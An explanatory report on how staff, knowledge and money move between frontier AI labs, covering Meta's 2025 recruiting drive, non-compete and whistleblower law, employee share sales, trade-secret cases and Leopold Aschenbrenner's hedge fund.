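OpenAI's outside assessors see the records that the company agrees to share. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a rival knows which training methods worked there and which failed, and redaction can't remove that knowledge. Frontier labs probably learn about one another mainly by hiring one another's staff, though this mostly helps people who are already insiders at some lab.

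### How Meta recruited in 2025

In spring 2025 Meta was falling behind. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed, and it had not released a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Fortune (2025) reported that it had also tried and failed to buy two startups, Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, turned to hiring people one at a time and drew up a list of the researchers he wanted.

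Mark Zuckerberg approached many of the researchers himself. According to The Hans India's *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s Bold AI Talent Hunt*, which cites Bloomberg, he sent emails and WhatsApp messages that mentioned each researcher's work and asked for a short conversation. Some recipients wondered whether the messages were from him. He met potential recruits at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He also visited people at their own homes, sometimes with homemade soup. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* credits this effort with winning over Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

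On 30 June Zuckerberg sent staff a memo introducing Meta Superintelligence Labs and eleven new researchers. Seven had worked on OpenAI's models, two came from Google DeepMind, and one each came from Anthropic and the voice startup Sesame. Fortune (2025) reported that more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined in the two months to late July, and that one of them, Shengjia Zhao, had become the group's chief scientist.

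Several recruits already had ties to Meta. Joel Pobar, the recruit from Anthropic, had previously spent 11 years at Meta. Alexandr Wang, who took charge of the new group, had worked with Zuckerberg for several years as head of the data company Scale AI. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale as part of the deal that brought him in.

Nat Friedman, effectively Wang's deputy, ran an AI investment firm and had served on a Meta advisory group for a year before he was hired. Zuckerberg wrote in the memo that Friedman therefore had "a good sense of our roadmap", and this knowledge helped him get the senior job. Meta also reportedly put billions of dollars into his firm's funds. Investment, personal acquaintance and hiring all played a part in his case, and it is hard to tell which of them gave him access.

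### What Meta offered and how OpenAI responded

Sam Altman gave the most famous figure, a signing bonus of $100 million. He was trying to keep his staff and had an interest in making Meta look desperate. WIRED reported packages of up to $300 million over four years. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called such reports false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's AI models team, is a better-documented case. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that Meta had offered him tens of millions of dollars a year. A later Bloomberg report, cited in Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*, valued the package at more than $200 million over several years. The two figures are consistent if the package covers about four years.

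The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Entrepreneur reported that it was worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. That total assumed the highest possible bonuses and a strong share price, according to *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount.

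*Mark Zuckerberg has a literal list of AI all-stars* (Paoli, 2025) quotes a memo in which OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He and Sam Altman were talking around the clock to people who had offers, and OpenAI was reviewing its pay, though Chen promised not to keep anyone in a way that was unfair to the rest. Altman told staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and that Meta had failed to get OpenAI's best people.

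Researchers who stayed at OpenAI therefore gained from Meta's offers too, but most people looking for a job at a lab did not. Meta was bidding for a few dozen people who had already built leading models, and by August it had paused most other hiring in the new group.

### Who had left again by September 2026

The first researchers left Meta Superintelligence Labs within two months. Gizmodo, citing WIRED and Business Insider, reported that at least three resigned and that two returned to OpenAI after less than a month. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025), a summary of a report in The Verge, lists only Ethan Knight as having left the core research team. The other two, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, had reportedly never started on that team.

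Pang's departure was a bigger loss. OpenAI recruited him for months, and he left Meta in early 2026 after about seven months in charge of its AI infrastructure. Tulloch announced his exit on 9 September. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Tulloch had waited until Meta launched its new Muse models the day before. According to The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was going to Anthropic, but neither company had confirmed it.

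Staff also moved in the other direction, to Meta. In April, three leaders of OpenAI's data-centre programme were about to join the company, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026). In August, Meta hired Luke Metz, another Thinking Machines co-founder (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026). Some researchers have now worked at the same companies more than once.

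| Researcher | Employers in order |
|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Meta, OpenAI, Thinking Machines, Meta, reportedly Anthropic |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI, Meta |
| Ruoming Pang | Google, Apple, Meta, OpenAI |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI, Thinking Machines, reportedly OpenAI |
| Noam Shazeer | Google, Character.AI, Google, OpenAI |

Shazeer's latest move came about two years after Google brought him back through its deal with Character.AI. Weng was the fourth Thinking Machines co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

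Employment terms make it easy for researchers to move between labs. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* points out that athletes often sign long contracts, while AI researchers can leave at almost any time. Companies usually retain people by handing over their shares gradually, but Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta had offered some researchers shares they could turn into cash within months. Such packages attract people quickly but give them less reason to stay. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the attraction was that people who joined before a stock market listing could expect a large payout soon.

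It is hard to tell whether the hiring drive was worth the money. Meta was unable to release competitive models in spring 2025 but had done so by autumn 2026, so the recruits may have done what Zuckerberg wanted before some of them left. But Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and better management, at a cost of a few million dollars, might also have helped.

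### What 535 million employment records show

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI workers in general gather at a few companies, which accounts of famous researchers can't show. Their paper, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, uses about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. The records come from Revelio Labs, which collects career data from online profiles.

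Li and colleagues counted a job as an AI job if its title or description contained any of 213 terms connected with AI. They then looked for people whose consecutive jobs were at different companies, treating subsidiaries as part of their parent, and counted a move as an AI move if the job the person left was an AI job. They built separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia for each year from 2010 to 2022. In each network, the companies were points, and each pair of companies had a link in each direction, weighted by the number of people who moved that way that year.

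They then tested for preferential attachment, the tendency of companies that have already hired many people to attract new ones faster. In their model, a company's chance of hiring the next worker is proportional to *k* raised to the power α, where *k* is the number of people it has hired so far. If α is 1, a company with ten times as many past hires attracts ten times as many new ones, and if α is greater than 1, it attracts more than ten times as many.

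For AI workers in the United States, α was 1.046, so a company with ten times the past hires had about 11 times the pull. For other American workers it was 0.965, or about nine times. In Southeast Asia the AI figure was 1.239, or about 17 times. The American advantage is small and could exist because some companies are always more attractive or richer than others. The researchers did not try to separate those explanations.

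AI hiring became more concentrated. The top tenth of companies hired 55.8 percent of the AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022. For other workers, the top tenth's share stayed near 83 percent throughout, so AI hiring was moving closer to the concentration that already existed elsewhere.

The leading companies still changed. Li and colleagues ranked companies with PageRank, a score that Google's founders devised for web pages. Each company's score is shared among the companies that hire its leavers, in proportion to how many each hires, so a company ranks highly if it hires from other highly ranked companies. The researchers called the top tenth of companies in each market the core. In the United States, an average of 72.6 percent of core companies in the market for AI workers stayed in the core from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 percent in the market for other workers.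 In Southeast Asia, the figures were 32 and 79.8 percent.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose the top ten of 100 companies hire 700 of the 1,000 AI workers who move in one year, and 750 of the 1,000 who move in the next. Hiring has become more concentrated, even if three of the second year's top ten are new to the group.

In 2022, the core of the American AI network was about 225 of its 2,255 companies, and much of the turnover could have been near the bottom of that group. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple held the top five places, so the turnover does not mean that a small company could easily have replaced Google. AI moves were also much rarer than other moves, so a few extra hires could shift a company's rank by chance.

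Companies with a more central position were worth slightly more the following year, about 2.3 percent for each standard deviation of centrality, after adjusting for the number of AI workers and other differences. Hiring from the right places may have helped them, or workers and investors may have noticed the same promising companies.

The study has two serious limits when applied to frontier labs. It ends in 2022, before most of the current boom, because later records are patchier. It also covers only publicly traded companies, which leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It is good evidence that AI workers were gathering at a few large companies before ChatGPT, but it doesn't establish whether Meta's recruiting made this better or worse.

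### Are researchers a centre of power themselves?

A lab's best people ought to have some power over it if they can leave for a rival at short notice. *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that they may have more power than their chief executives. It cites an AI specialist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number had since grown, but labs still cannot replace these people quickly because training them takes years. They also understand the technology better than regulators do, and can change what a lab builds long before a legislature could act.

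The essay describes staff who opposed military contracts, asked the SEC to investigate their employer and demanded protection for whistleblowers. It suggests that they could go further and insist on a board seat or a works council, a staff body that managers have to consult. It concedes that no single employee can stop a release, because executives control the computing budget.

Meta's offers a few months later supported the claim about scarcity. The essay had put a standout researcher's pay at $5 million a year, and some of the reported offers were at least ten times that. But the essay also assumes that staff have less reason than their bosses to maximise the share price, which is much harder to believe of people who hold tens of millions of dollars in shares.

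OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 fits both views. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the threat to leave unless Altman returned. The threat worked because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. The employees were also about to sell shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, which Altman's dismissal had put in doubt. They may well have wanted him back for other reasons, but they also had a financial interest in his return.

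In at least one case, staff pushed a company to give up a contract. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. By then, a Google researcher who objected would have had trouble finding a frontier lab that refused military work.

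The small number of employers limits researchers' power more generally. Someone who thinks Anthropic is moving too fast can go to OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, but all of them are trying to move at least as fast. Leaving the field is a clearer protest, though one resignation has little effect on a lab of several thousand people. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 over fears that the company and its rivals were racing to build something nobody could control, according to 杨's summary.

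A small group of employers can also cooperate against their staff. In the 2000s Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and other companies agreed not to recruit one another's employees. The US Justice Department made them stop in 2010, and the four named companies later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by engineers who said the agreements had held down their pay. Meta's recruiting in 2025 suggests that the labs had no such agreement, or at least that Meta was not part of it.

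A shared outlook weakens collective action too. If most staff joined because they think the lab should build powerful AI before someone worse does, few will strike to slow it down. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has worried that new recruits come to Anthropic for the money and not the mission. People who come only for the money would probably be even less likely to risk losing it by striking.

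Researchers seem to have a lot of power over their own work. Axios reported that they care about computing power, a say in what gets built and the freedom to follow their preferred approach. A researcher with five offers can bargain over all three. The choice of what to research shapes later models, though that is different from deciding as a group whether the company should release one. Some researchers also expect their bargaining power to fade as AI takes over more of the research, which gives them a reason to cash in now.

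### The engineers who left Fairchild

Silicon Valley's chip industry grew out of a series of similar departures. In 1957 eight researchers left the laboratory of William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, because they could no longer stand his management. They too got their money partly through a personal connection. One of them, Eugene Kleiner, wrote for help to the New York brokerage that handled his father's account. A young banker there, Arthur Rock, found them a backer, Fairchild Camera and Instrument, and they founded Fairchild Semiconductor.

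The parent company bought out the eight founders in 1959 for $3 million and was slow to give later engineers a stake. Four of the founders left in 1961 to start a chip business for what became Teledyne. Charles Sporck, who ran manufacturing, went to National Semiconductor in 1967. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left to found Intel in 1968, and Jerry Sanders and several colleagues started AMD the following year.

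AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, argued in *Regional Advantage* (1994) that this kind of movement explained why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Both had strong universities and military funding. But Boston's big computer companies, such as Digital Equipment, did nearly everything themselves and expected loyalty. In California, engineers changed jobs often, discussed technical problems with friends at rival firms and saw failure as a normal part of a career. Knowledge spread quickly, and many small companies could try different things at once.

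AI researchers in San Francisco behave much like Saxenian's engineers, but founding an AI lab takes far more money than founding a chip company did. Rock raised $2.5 million to start Intel, a little over $20 million in today's money. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in its first round, and four of its founders still left for bigger companies. A few people can start a new company, as Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, did when he left with three senior colleagues in August 2026. Most researchers who want to train the largest models have to work for a company that already owns the computers.

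The benefits Saxenian described depended on people leaving to try things that their old employer would not. When the same researchers circulate among five labs, good ideas, including ideas about safety, still spread, but the number of separate approaches may not grow, and the labs could even become more alike.

### California's rule on non-compete agreements

Ronald Gilson, a law professor, accepted much of Saxenian's account in a 1999 article but thought she had overlooked the law on non-compete agreements, which bar a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. Massachusetts courts enforced reasonable ones. California has refused to enforce them since 1872, under what is now section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, which voids contracts that stop anyone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or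 leave a partnership.

In Gilson's account, a non-compete of one or two years keeps an engineer's knowledge from competitors until much of it is out of date. Without one, the employer has to sue over trade secrets, and it is difficult to prove which parts of an engineer's knowledge belong to the company. Every company in California therefore loses some knowledge to its rivals and gains some of theirs. All of them may be better off as a result, but no company would give up its non-competes while its rivals kept theirs. California law ruled out non-competes for every company long before the chip industry existed.

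Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of this in a 2006 study of American job changes. People in the computer industry changed jobs more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters in other states. Those elsewhere in California also changed jobs more often than those in other states, as Gilson's theory predicts. But Californians in other industries did not change jobs unusually often, so the law can't be the whole explanation. It may matter mainly in fields where one company's knowledge is very useful to another.

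Michigan provided a better test. It had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban as part of an antitrust reform, apparently without noticing. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) used patents to see what happened to inventors' careers. A patent usually names both the inventor and the company that owns it, so an inventor whose next patent belongs to a different company has probably changed jobs.

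They compared inventors in Michigan with inventors in states that still did not enforce non-competes, before and after 1985. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to the other states, and by more for inventors who specialised in a narrow field and those whose skills were most useful to their current employer. The researchers adjusted for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan and might have affected mobility independently of the law. Marx and Fleming later found, with Jasjit Singh, that the legal change also drove inventors, especially the more productive ones, from Michigan to states that did not enforce non-competes.

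The method misses anyone who did not patent both before and after a move, and a Detroit engineer in the 1980s did very different work from someone who trains language models. But AI researchers are among the most specialised workers, so non-competes would probably reduce their mobility by more than the Michigan average. If California enforced non-competes, Meta could not have assembled its team in a few months. It would have had to wait or pay OpenAI to release people.

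Labs in California have other ways to discourage staff from leaving, though none stops a determined researcher from starting a new job right away. They can delay handing over shares or sue over trade secrets. Anthropic's staff lose their special votes if they join a competitor.

### Google DeepMind's London contracts

English courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than is reasonable. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that London-based Google DeepMind was using them for some of its British staff. They lasted six months for some researchers and up to a year for senior ones, who were still paid during that time. Google said that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted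 him in despair about the clauses, and he urged people not to sign them.

Researchers under a year-long non-compete on full pay keep their income, and a company that has spent billions on a model has a fair interest in keeping its methods secret for a while. But AI changes so quickly that a researcher who stops work when one generation of models comes out may return after the next has replaced it, and a startup that wants to hire that person may not be able to wait. In 2023 the British government proposed limiting non-competes to three months, but it had not made this law when it lost office in 2024.

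Google benefits from both legal systems. It can hire an OpenAI researcher in San Francisco who is free to start at once, while one of its own employees in London who wants to join OpenAI may have to spend a year not working first.

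## What staff may own, sell and say, and former staff who invest

A non-compete temporarily stops a researcher from working for rivals. Labs also have rules about what staff may say after they leave, when they can sell their shares and which files they can take. Until 2024, OpenAI used former employees' shares to keep them silent.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the promise existed would break it. According to a passage on Simon Willison's Weblog, people who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity (the stake they had already earned). That equity was probably worth millions of dollars for many of them.

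OpenAI threatened to take back pay that departing staff had already earned, whereas an ordinary severance deal offers extra money in return for a promise. The company's exit letter gave them 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity, and Gizmodo reported that some had only a week. Other documents let OpenAI decide who could take part in share sales, which was nearly as serious a threat because a stake in a private company is of little use to someone who can never sell it.

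Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. He called it "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai", in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and his signature. He may have signed them without reading closely, but several senior executives had also approved papers containing the terms.

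Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from their promises not to criticize the company, except where it had made the same promise to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, had refused to sign the papers even though he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth. He kept his equity after the change.

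Anthropic had also asked some departing staff to promise not to criticise it. A co-founder acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce those promises against people who raised safety concerns. There is no sign that Anthropic threatened equity that people had already earned.

Both companies still require former staff to keep company secrets. A former researcher can now say that OpenAI is reckless, but generally can't publish the internal test results that might prove it. Many former staff also still hold shares, which gives them a financial reason to keep quiet even when no contract requires it.

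### What the law protects in 2026

US law already limited such promises. An SEC rule forbids any agreement that stops people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, and in July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to examine whether OpenAI's agreements had broken that rule. But the rule doesn't cover every safety concern, because a lab can build a dangerous model without misleading investors or otherwise breaking securities law.

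California filled part of this gap with a law that took effect in January 2026. A frontier lab may not punish staff who tell the authorities, or a manager with power to act, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large labs must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The protection from punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same problem would have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe is illegal.

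A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover more people. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. Under the bill, a worker could report a security hole or safety failure to Congress, the Justice Department or a boss. If the company retaliated, the worker could win back the job and double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Grassley argues that the labs' severance and confidentiality agreements discourage people from going to the government. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had backed the bill. The bill went to the committee that deals with health and labour, not Grassley's, and Legisletter showed no further action by June 2026.

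Neither the California law nor the bill would do much to protect someone who takes a concern to a newspaper. OpenAI's agreements had banned public criticism, and former staff who want to speak publicly still depend mainly on the company's promise not to punish them.

### When staff can turn shares into money

OpenAI began holding tender offers early on, in which the company arranges for staff to sell shares. In *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares*, Mascarenhas counted nearly $3 billion in sales by current and former staff between 2021 and early 2025.

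OpenAI did not always let current and former staff sell shares on equal terms. Palazzolo and Victor reported in *OpenAI Expands $86 Billion Tender Offer, Inviting Former Employees* that the company let former staff into the sale that Altman's dismissal had put in doubt. But in some sales it had let current staff sell up to $10 million each and former staff only $2 million. In June 2024, soon after the row over the exit agreements, it promised equal limits.

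| Sale | Buyer | Who could sell | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2024 | SoftBank | About 400 current and former staff | $10 million |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic | Current and former staff with two years' service | 20 percent of their equity, up to $2 million |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, MGX and others | Current and former staff who had held shares for two years | $30 million |
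| Anthropic, early 2026 | Outside investors | Staff | Unknown |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI | Current and former staff | Unknown |

Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* that SoftBank paid $210 a share in the 2024 sale. For the next sale, OpenAI tripled the limit on how much each employee could sell because investors asked it to, according to The Decoder, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The limit also restricted how much outsiders could buy, so the investors had good reason to want it raised.

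More than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and about 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. Those 75 sold about $2.25 billion, or about a third of the total. The others averaged a little over $8 million each.

In summer 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of employees' shares at the $852 billion valuation of its last funding round, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that cites people familiar with the deal. Outside investors such as Thrive and SoftBank had bought shares in earlier sales but got none in this one. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, so investors in that round had in effect funded the purchase without getting the employees' shares.

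Anthropic had the opposite problem in early 2026, when investors reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, more than its staff offered to sell. Some staff probably expected a better price after a stock market listing, and anyone who sold near the opening price in November got one. According to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), staff at the two labs had cashed out a total of $14 billion by June, before OpenAI's latest purchase.

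Staff who wanted to sell more, or sooner, could not legally do it through a special purpose vehicle without the company's consent.

### Files that left Google and xAI

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that run its AI data centres. According to the US government's indictment, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. He then founded another and told potential investors that it could reproduce and improve on Google's computing platform. In December 2023, while he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office to make it look as if he was at work.

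In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that the files were hardly secret because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury disagreed, but such wide access was still a security weakness. Google learned of Ding's company only after he had resigned, more than a year and a half after the copying began.

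In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer on its Grok models, alleging that its secrets were going to a competitor, OpenAI. According to xAI's complaint, Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files shortly before resigning. The judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

xAI then sued OpenAI itself, claiming that it had hired several xAI employees to get at its secrets. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to file a new version, because xAI had described what its former employees did and very little that OpenAI did. Hiring a rival's engineer is legal, even if the engineer turns out to have taken something. To win, xAI would have to show that OpenAI encouraged the copying or used the files.

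An employee can also profit from a secret without telling anyone. WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as the date of a product launch. OpenAI did not name the employee. No frontier lab appears to have announced dismissing anyone for using its confidential information to trade shares, though a company would have little reason to announce it.

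### Vetting staff without sorting them by nationality

The case for stricter vetting is that one employee can steal work that cost billions of dollars. The labs think some of that work is dangerous as well as valuable, and foreign governments have reasons to want it. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their checks on staff and applicants because of worries about Chinese spying.

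The objection is that such checks fall mainly on people from China, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Researchers from China are also a large part of the workforce. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. A lab that treated all its Chinese researchers as suspects would lose some of its best people to competitors. When Yao Shunyu moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025, he wrote that Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation" accounted for about 40 percent of his decision.

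American law also generally bars employers, including labs, from rejecting people because of their national origin, and lets them insist on citizens only where a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX had said that export controls required it to refuse them, which the department disputed. The government dropped the case in 2025, after the change of administration.

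Nationality would have been a poor guide in these cases anyway. Screening by nationality might have picked out Ding, along with thousands of innocent colleagues, but xAI's files were allegedly going to another American lab, and a bet on a launch date needs no foreign connection. It seems better to watch what people do: whether they have a second job, need the files they open, or copy a great deal just before leaving. A lab can apply those checks to everyone, including senior staff. But this puts everyone under closer surveillance, and an employee gathering evidence of a safety problem may look much like one who is stealing.

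### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

When Leopold Aschenbrenner left OpenAI, he took mostly ideas and contacts with him, and outsiders gave him billions of dollars to invest because of them. He had worked at Bankman-Fried's Future Fund before joining OpenAI in 2023 to research how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves.

OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He said he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers, as people there often did (Fortune, 2025). He thought the real reason was a memo in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denied that his security complaints had led to his dismissal. Grassley's bill might well have protected him for the memo, but probably not for sharing the document.

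Two months later he published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, which argued that AI as capable as people was coming soon, and launched a hedge fund of the same name. An AI governance expert told Fortune that the essay took "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. That is a fair description of what he was selling, because he could tell which of the labs' beliefs to take seriously and investors outside San Francisco could not easily do so.

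The fund's first backers were Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Collison had met him at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman got in touch after reading one of his blog posts. Friedman and Gross later took senior AI jobs at Meta, so two people at one frontier lab had money in a fund that owned part of another lab. According to 鲍's *AI股神爆仓”前*, a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, the trading firm Jane Street, which had bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares, also invested.

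Pension funds and university endowments supply much of the money for most large hedge funds, but they mostly stayed away because he had no investment record. His investors were mainly rich individuals and their family offices. 鲍 attributes the investor list largely to his social network, and several of the investors came to his wedding.

The fund had more than $1.5 billion in October 2025 and a reported $45 billion at its peak in July 2026. Its official filings are much less clear, because the quarterly holdings report, the SEC's Form 13F, covers American-listed shares and some options but leaves out private companies, cash, most foreign shares and bets made by borrowing shares to sell.

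| Date | Total on the form | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | $13.68 billion | $8.46 billion in put options on chip companies |
| 30 June 2026 | $20.24 billion | Large holdings in memory, power and computing companies |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.58 billion | About $1 billion in call options, $441 million in SharonAI |

A put option gains value when a share falls, and a call option when it rises. The form counts both at the full value of the underlying shares, which can be many times what the fund paid. By that count, more than 60 percent of the March total was a bet against chip makers (*Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F*, 2026). *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026) argues that the September drop was real, but that nobody can work out the fund's actual exposure from the form.

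The fund mostly invested in companies that supply what AI companies need. Fortune (2026) described its thesis as a bet that electricity and computing power would be the scarce resources, and its largest listed holding early that year was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. The fund also built up a large private stake in Anthropic, which did not appear in its 13F filings.

In July 2026 the strategy nearly destroyed the fund. The fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, and when memory and data-centre shares fell by about 30 percent, the banks demanded more collateral. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that Aschenbrenner tried to sell $3.5 billion of his Anthropic shares to raise cash. According to The Currency, someone phoned one potential buyer to offer some of the shares and said the deal had to close overnight.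 Under Anthropic's rules a sale would have needed its board's approval, which would have been hard to get by morning.

The Anthropic sale fell through, and the hedge fund Citadel bought most of the listed shares at more than 10 percent below their market price. Situational Awareness survived with about $10 billion after losing 67 percent in July. That loss implies it began the month with closer to $30 billion than $45 billion of investors' money, so the $45 billion figure may include some borrowed money.

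Within days he had put another $400 million into a private company, according to 金融界's *断臂求生后重返投资 “AI股神”的对冲基金再出手押注4亿美元* (2026). Despite its July losses, the fund was up 88.5 percent for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Anthropic was the fund's biggest private holding until it listed in November. If the fund still owns those shares on 31 December, they should appear on its next 13F. By November he was considering investing with borrowed money again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

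Aschenbrenner remained close to people at the labs. He hosted happy hours for OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, and a former roommate, Sholto Douglas, leads a technical team at Anthropic. His wife, Avital Balwit, whom he met at the Future Fund, is Dario Amodei's chief of staff. An adviser to Aschenbrenner's own fund, who had also invested in it, told Fortune that Aschenbrenner and his research director were insiders building a fund around their view, not outsiders looking for opportunities.

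There is no public evidence that anyone at a lab gave him confidential information, and much of his success can be explained without it. The bet on power and chips followed from an essay that anyone could read for free. His contacts probably helped more with raising money, and perhaps with getting Anthropic shares when the company could choose its shareholders. Neither he nor Anthropic has explained how the fund got the shares.

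### Where expertise becomes inside information

The US Supreme Court held in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) that trading on secret information is illegal only if the trader owes a duty to somebody. Broadly, the information must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

Directors and staff owe this duty to their own company's shareholders. Under *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), people also break the law if they secretly trade on information that an employer or client entrusted to them, even if the shares are in a different company. A friend who trades on a tip is liable if the insider gave it for some personal benefit and the friend knew, or should have known, that giving it was a breach. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the court held that the benefit need not be money, and that a gift of information to a relative or friend who trades on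 it is enough.

A former OpenAI researcher who concludes from years of training models that labs will need far more memory chips can legally buy shares in a company that makes them. But suppose a friend still at OpenAI mentions, as a favour, that OpenAI will announce a huge order from one chipmaker on Monday. If the researcher buys that chipmaker's shares before the announcement, both of them have probably broken the law. When OpenAI announced such a deal with AMD in October 2025, AMD's shares rose about 24 percent in a day.

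Most conversations at a party are somewhere between the two. A researcher may say that the next model is going well, or simply look unworried when a competitor releases something impressive. Investors may lawfully combine such hints with public facts, as long as no single hint is material by itself. Materiality is harder to judge with AI labs than with most companies, because a single training run can affect the sales of several listed suppliers. Knowledge also goes out of date. What Aschenbrenner knew of OpenAI's plans in April 2024 was probably worth little to a trader two years later, while a friend's remark from last week might be worth a lot.

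Lab staff may be more exposed to insider trading claims than they realise. In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought options on Incyte, a similar company, and he made about $107,000 when Incyte's shares rose on news of the deal. A jury found him liable in 2024, partly because Medivation's policy had banned using its secrets to trade in other companies. An engineer who bought a supplier's shares before her lab announced a big order could face a similar claim.

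The rules also apply to private companies, and to companies that buy shares from their own staff. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a family-owned maker of skin treatments, for buying back employees' shares cheaply while hiding that outside investors valued the company far more highly. Nobody has accused OpenAI of anything similar, but when it bought $7 billion of shares in 2026, it knew much more about its prospects than the former employees who were selling.

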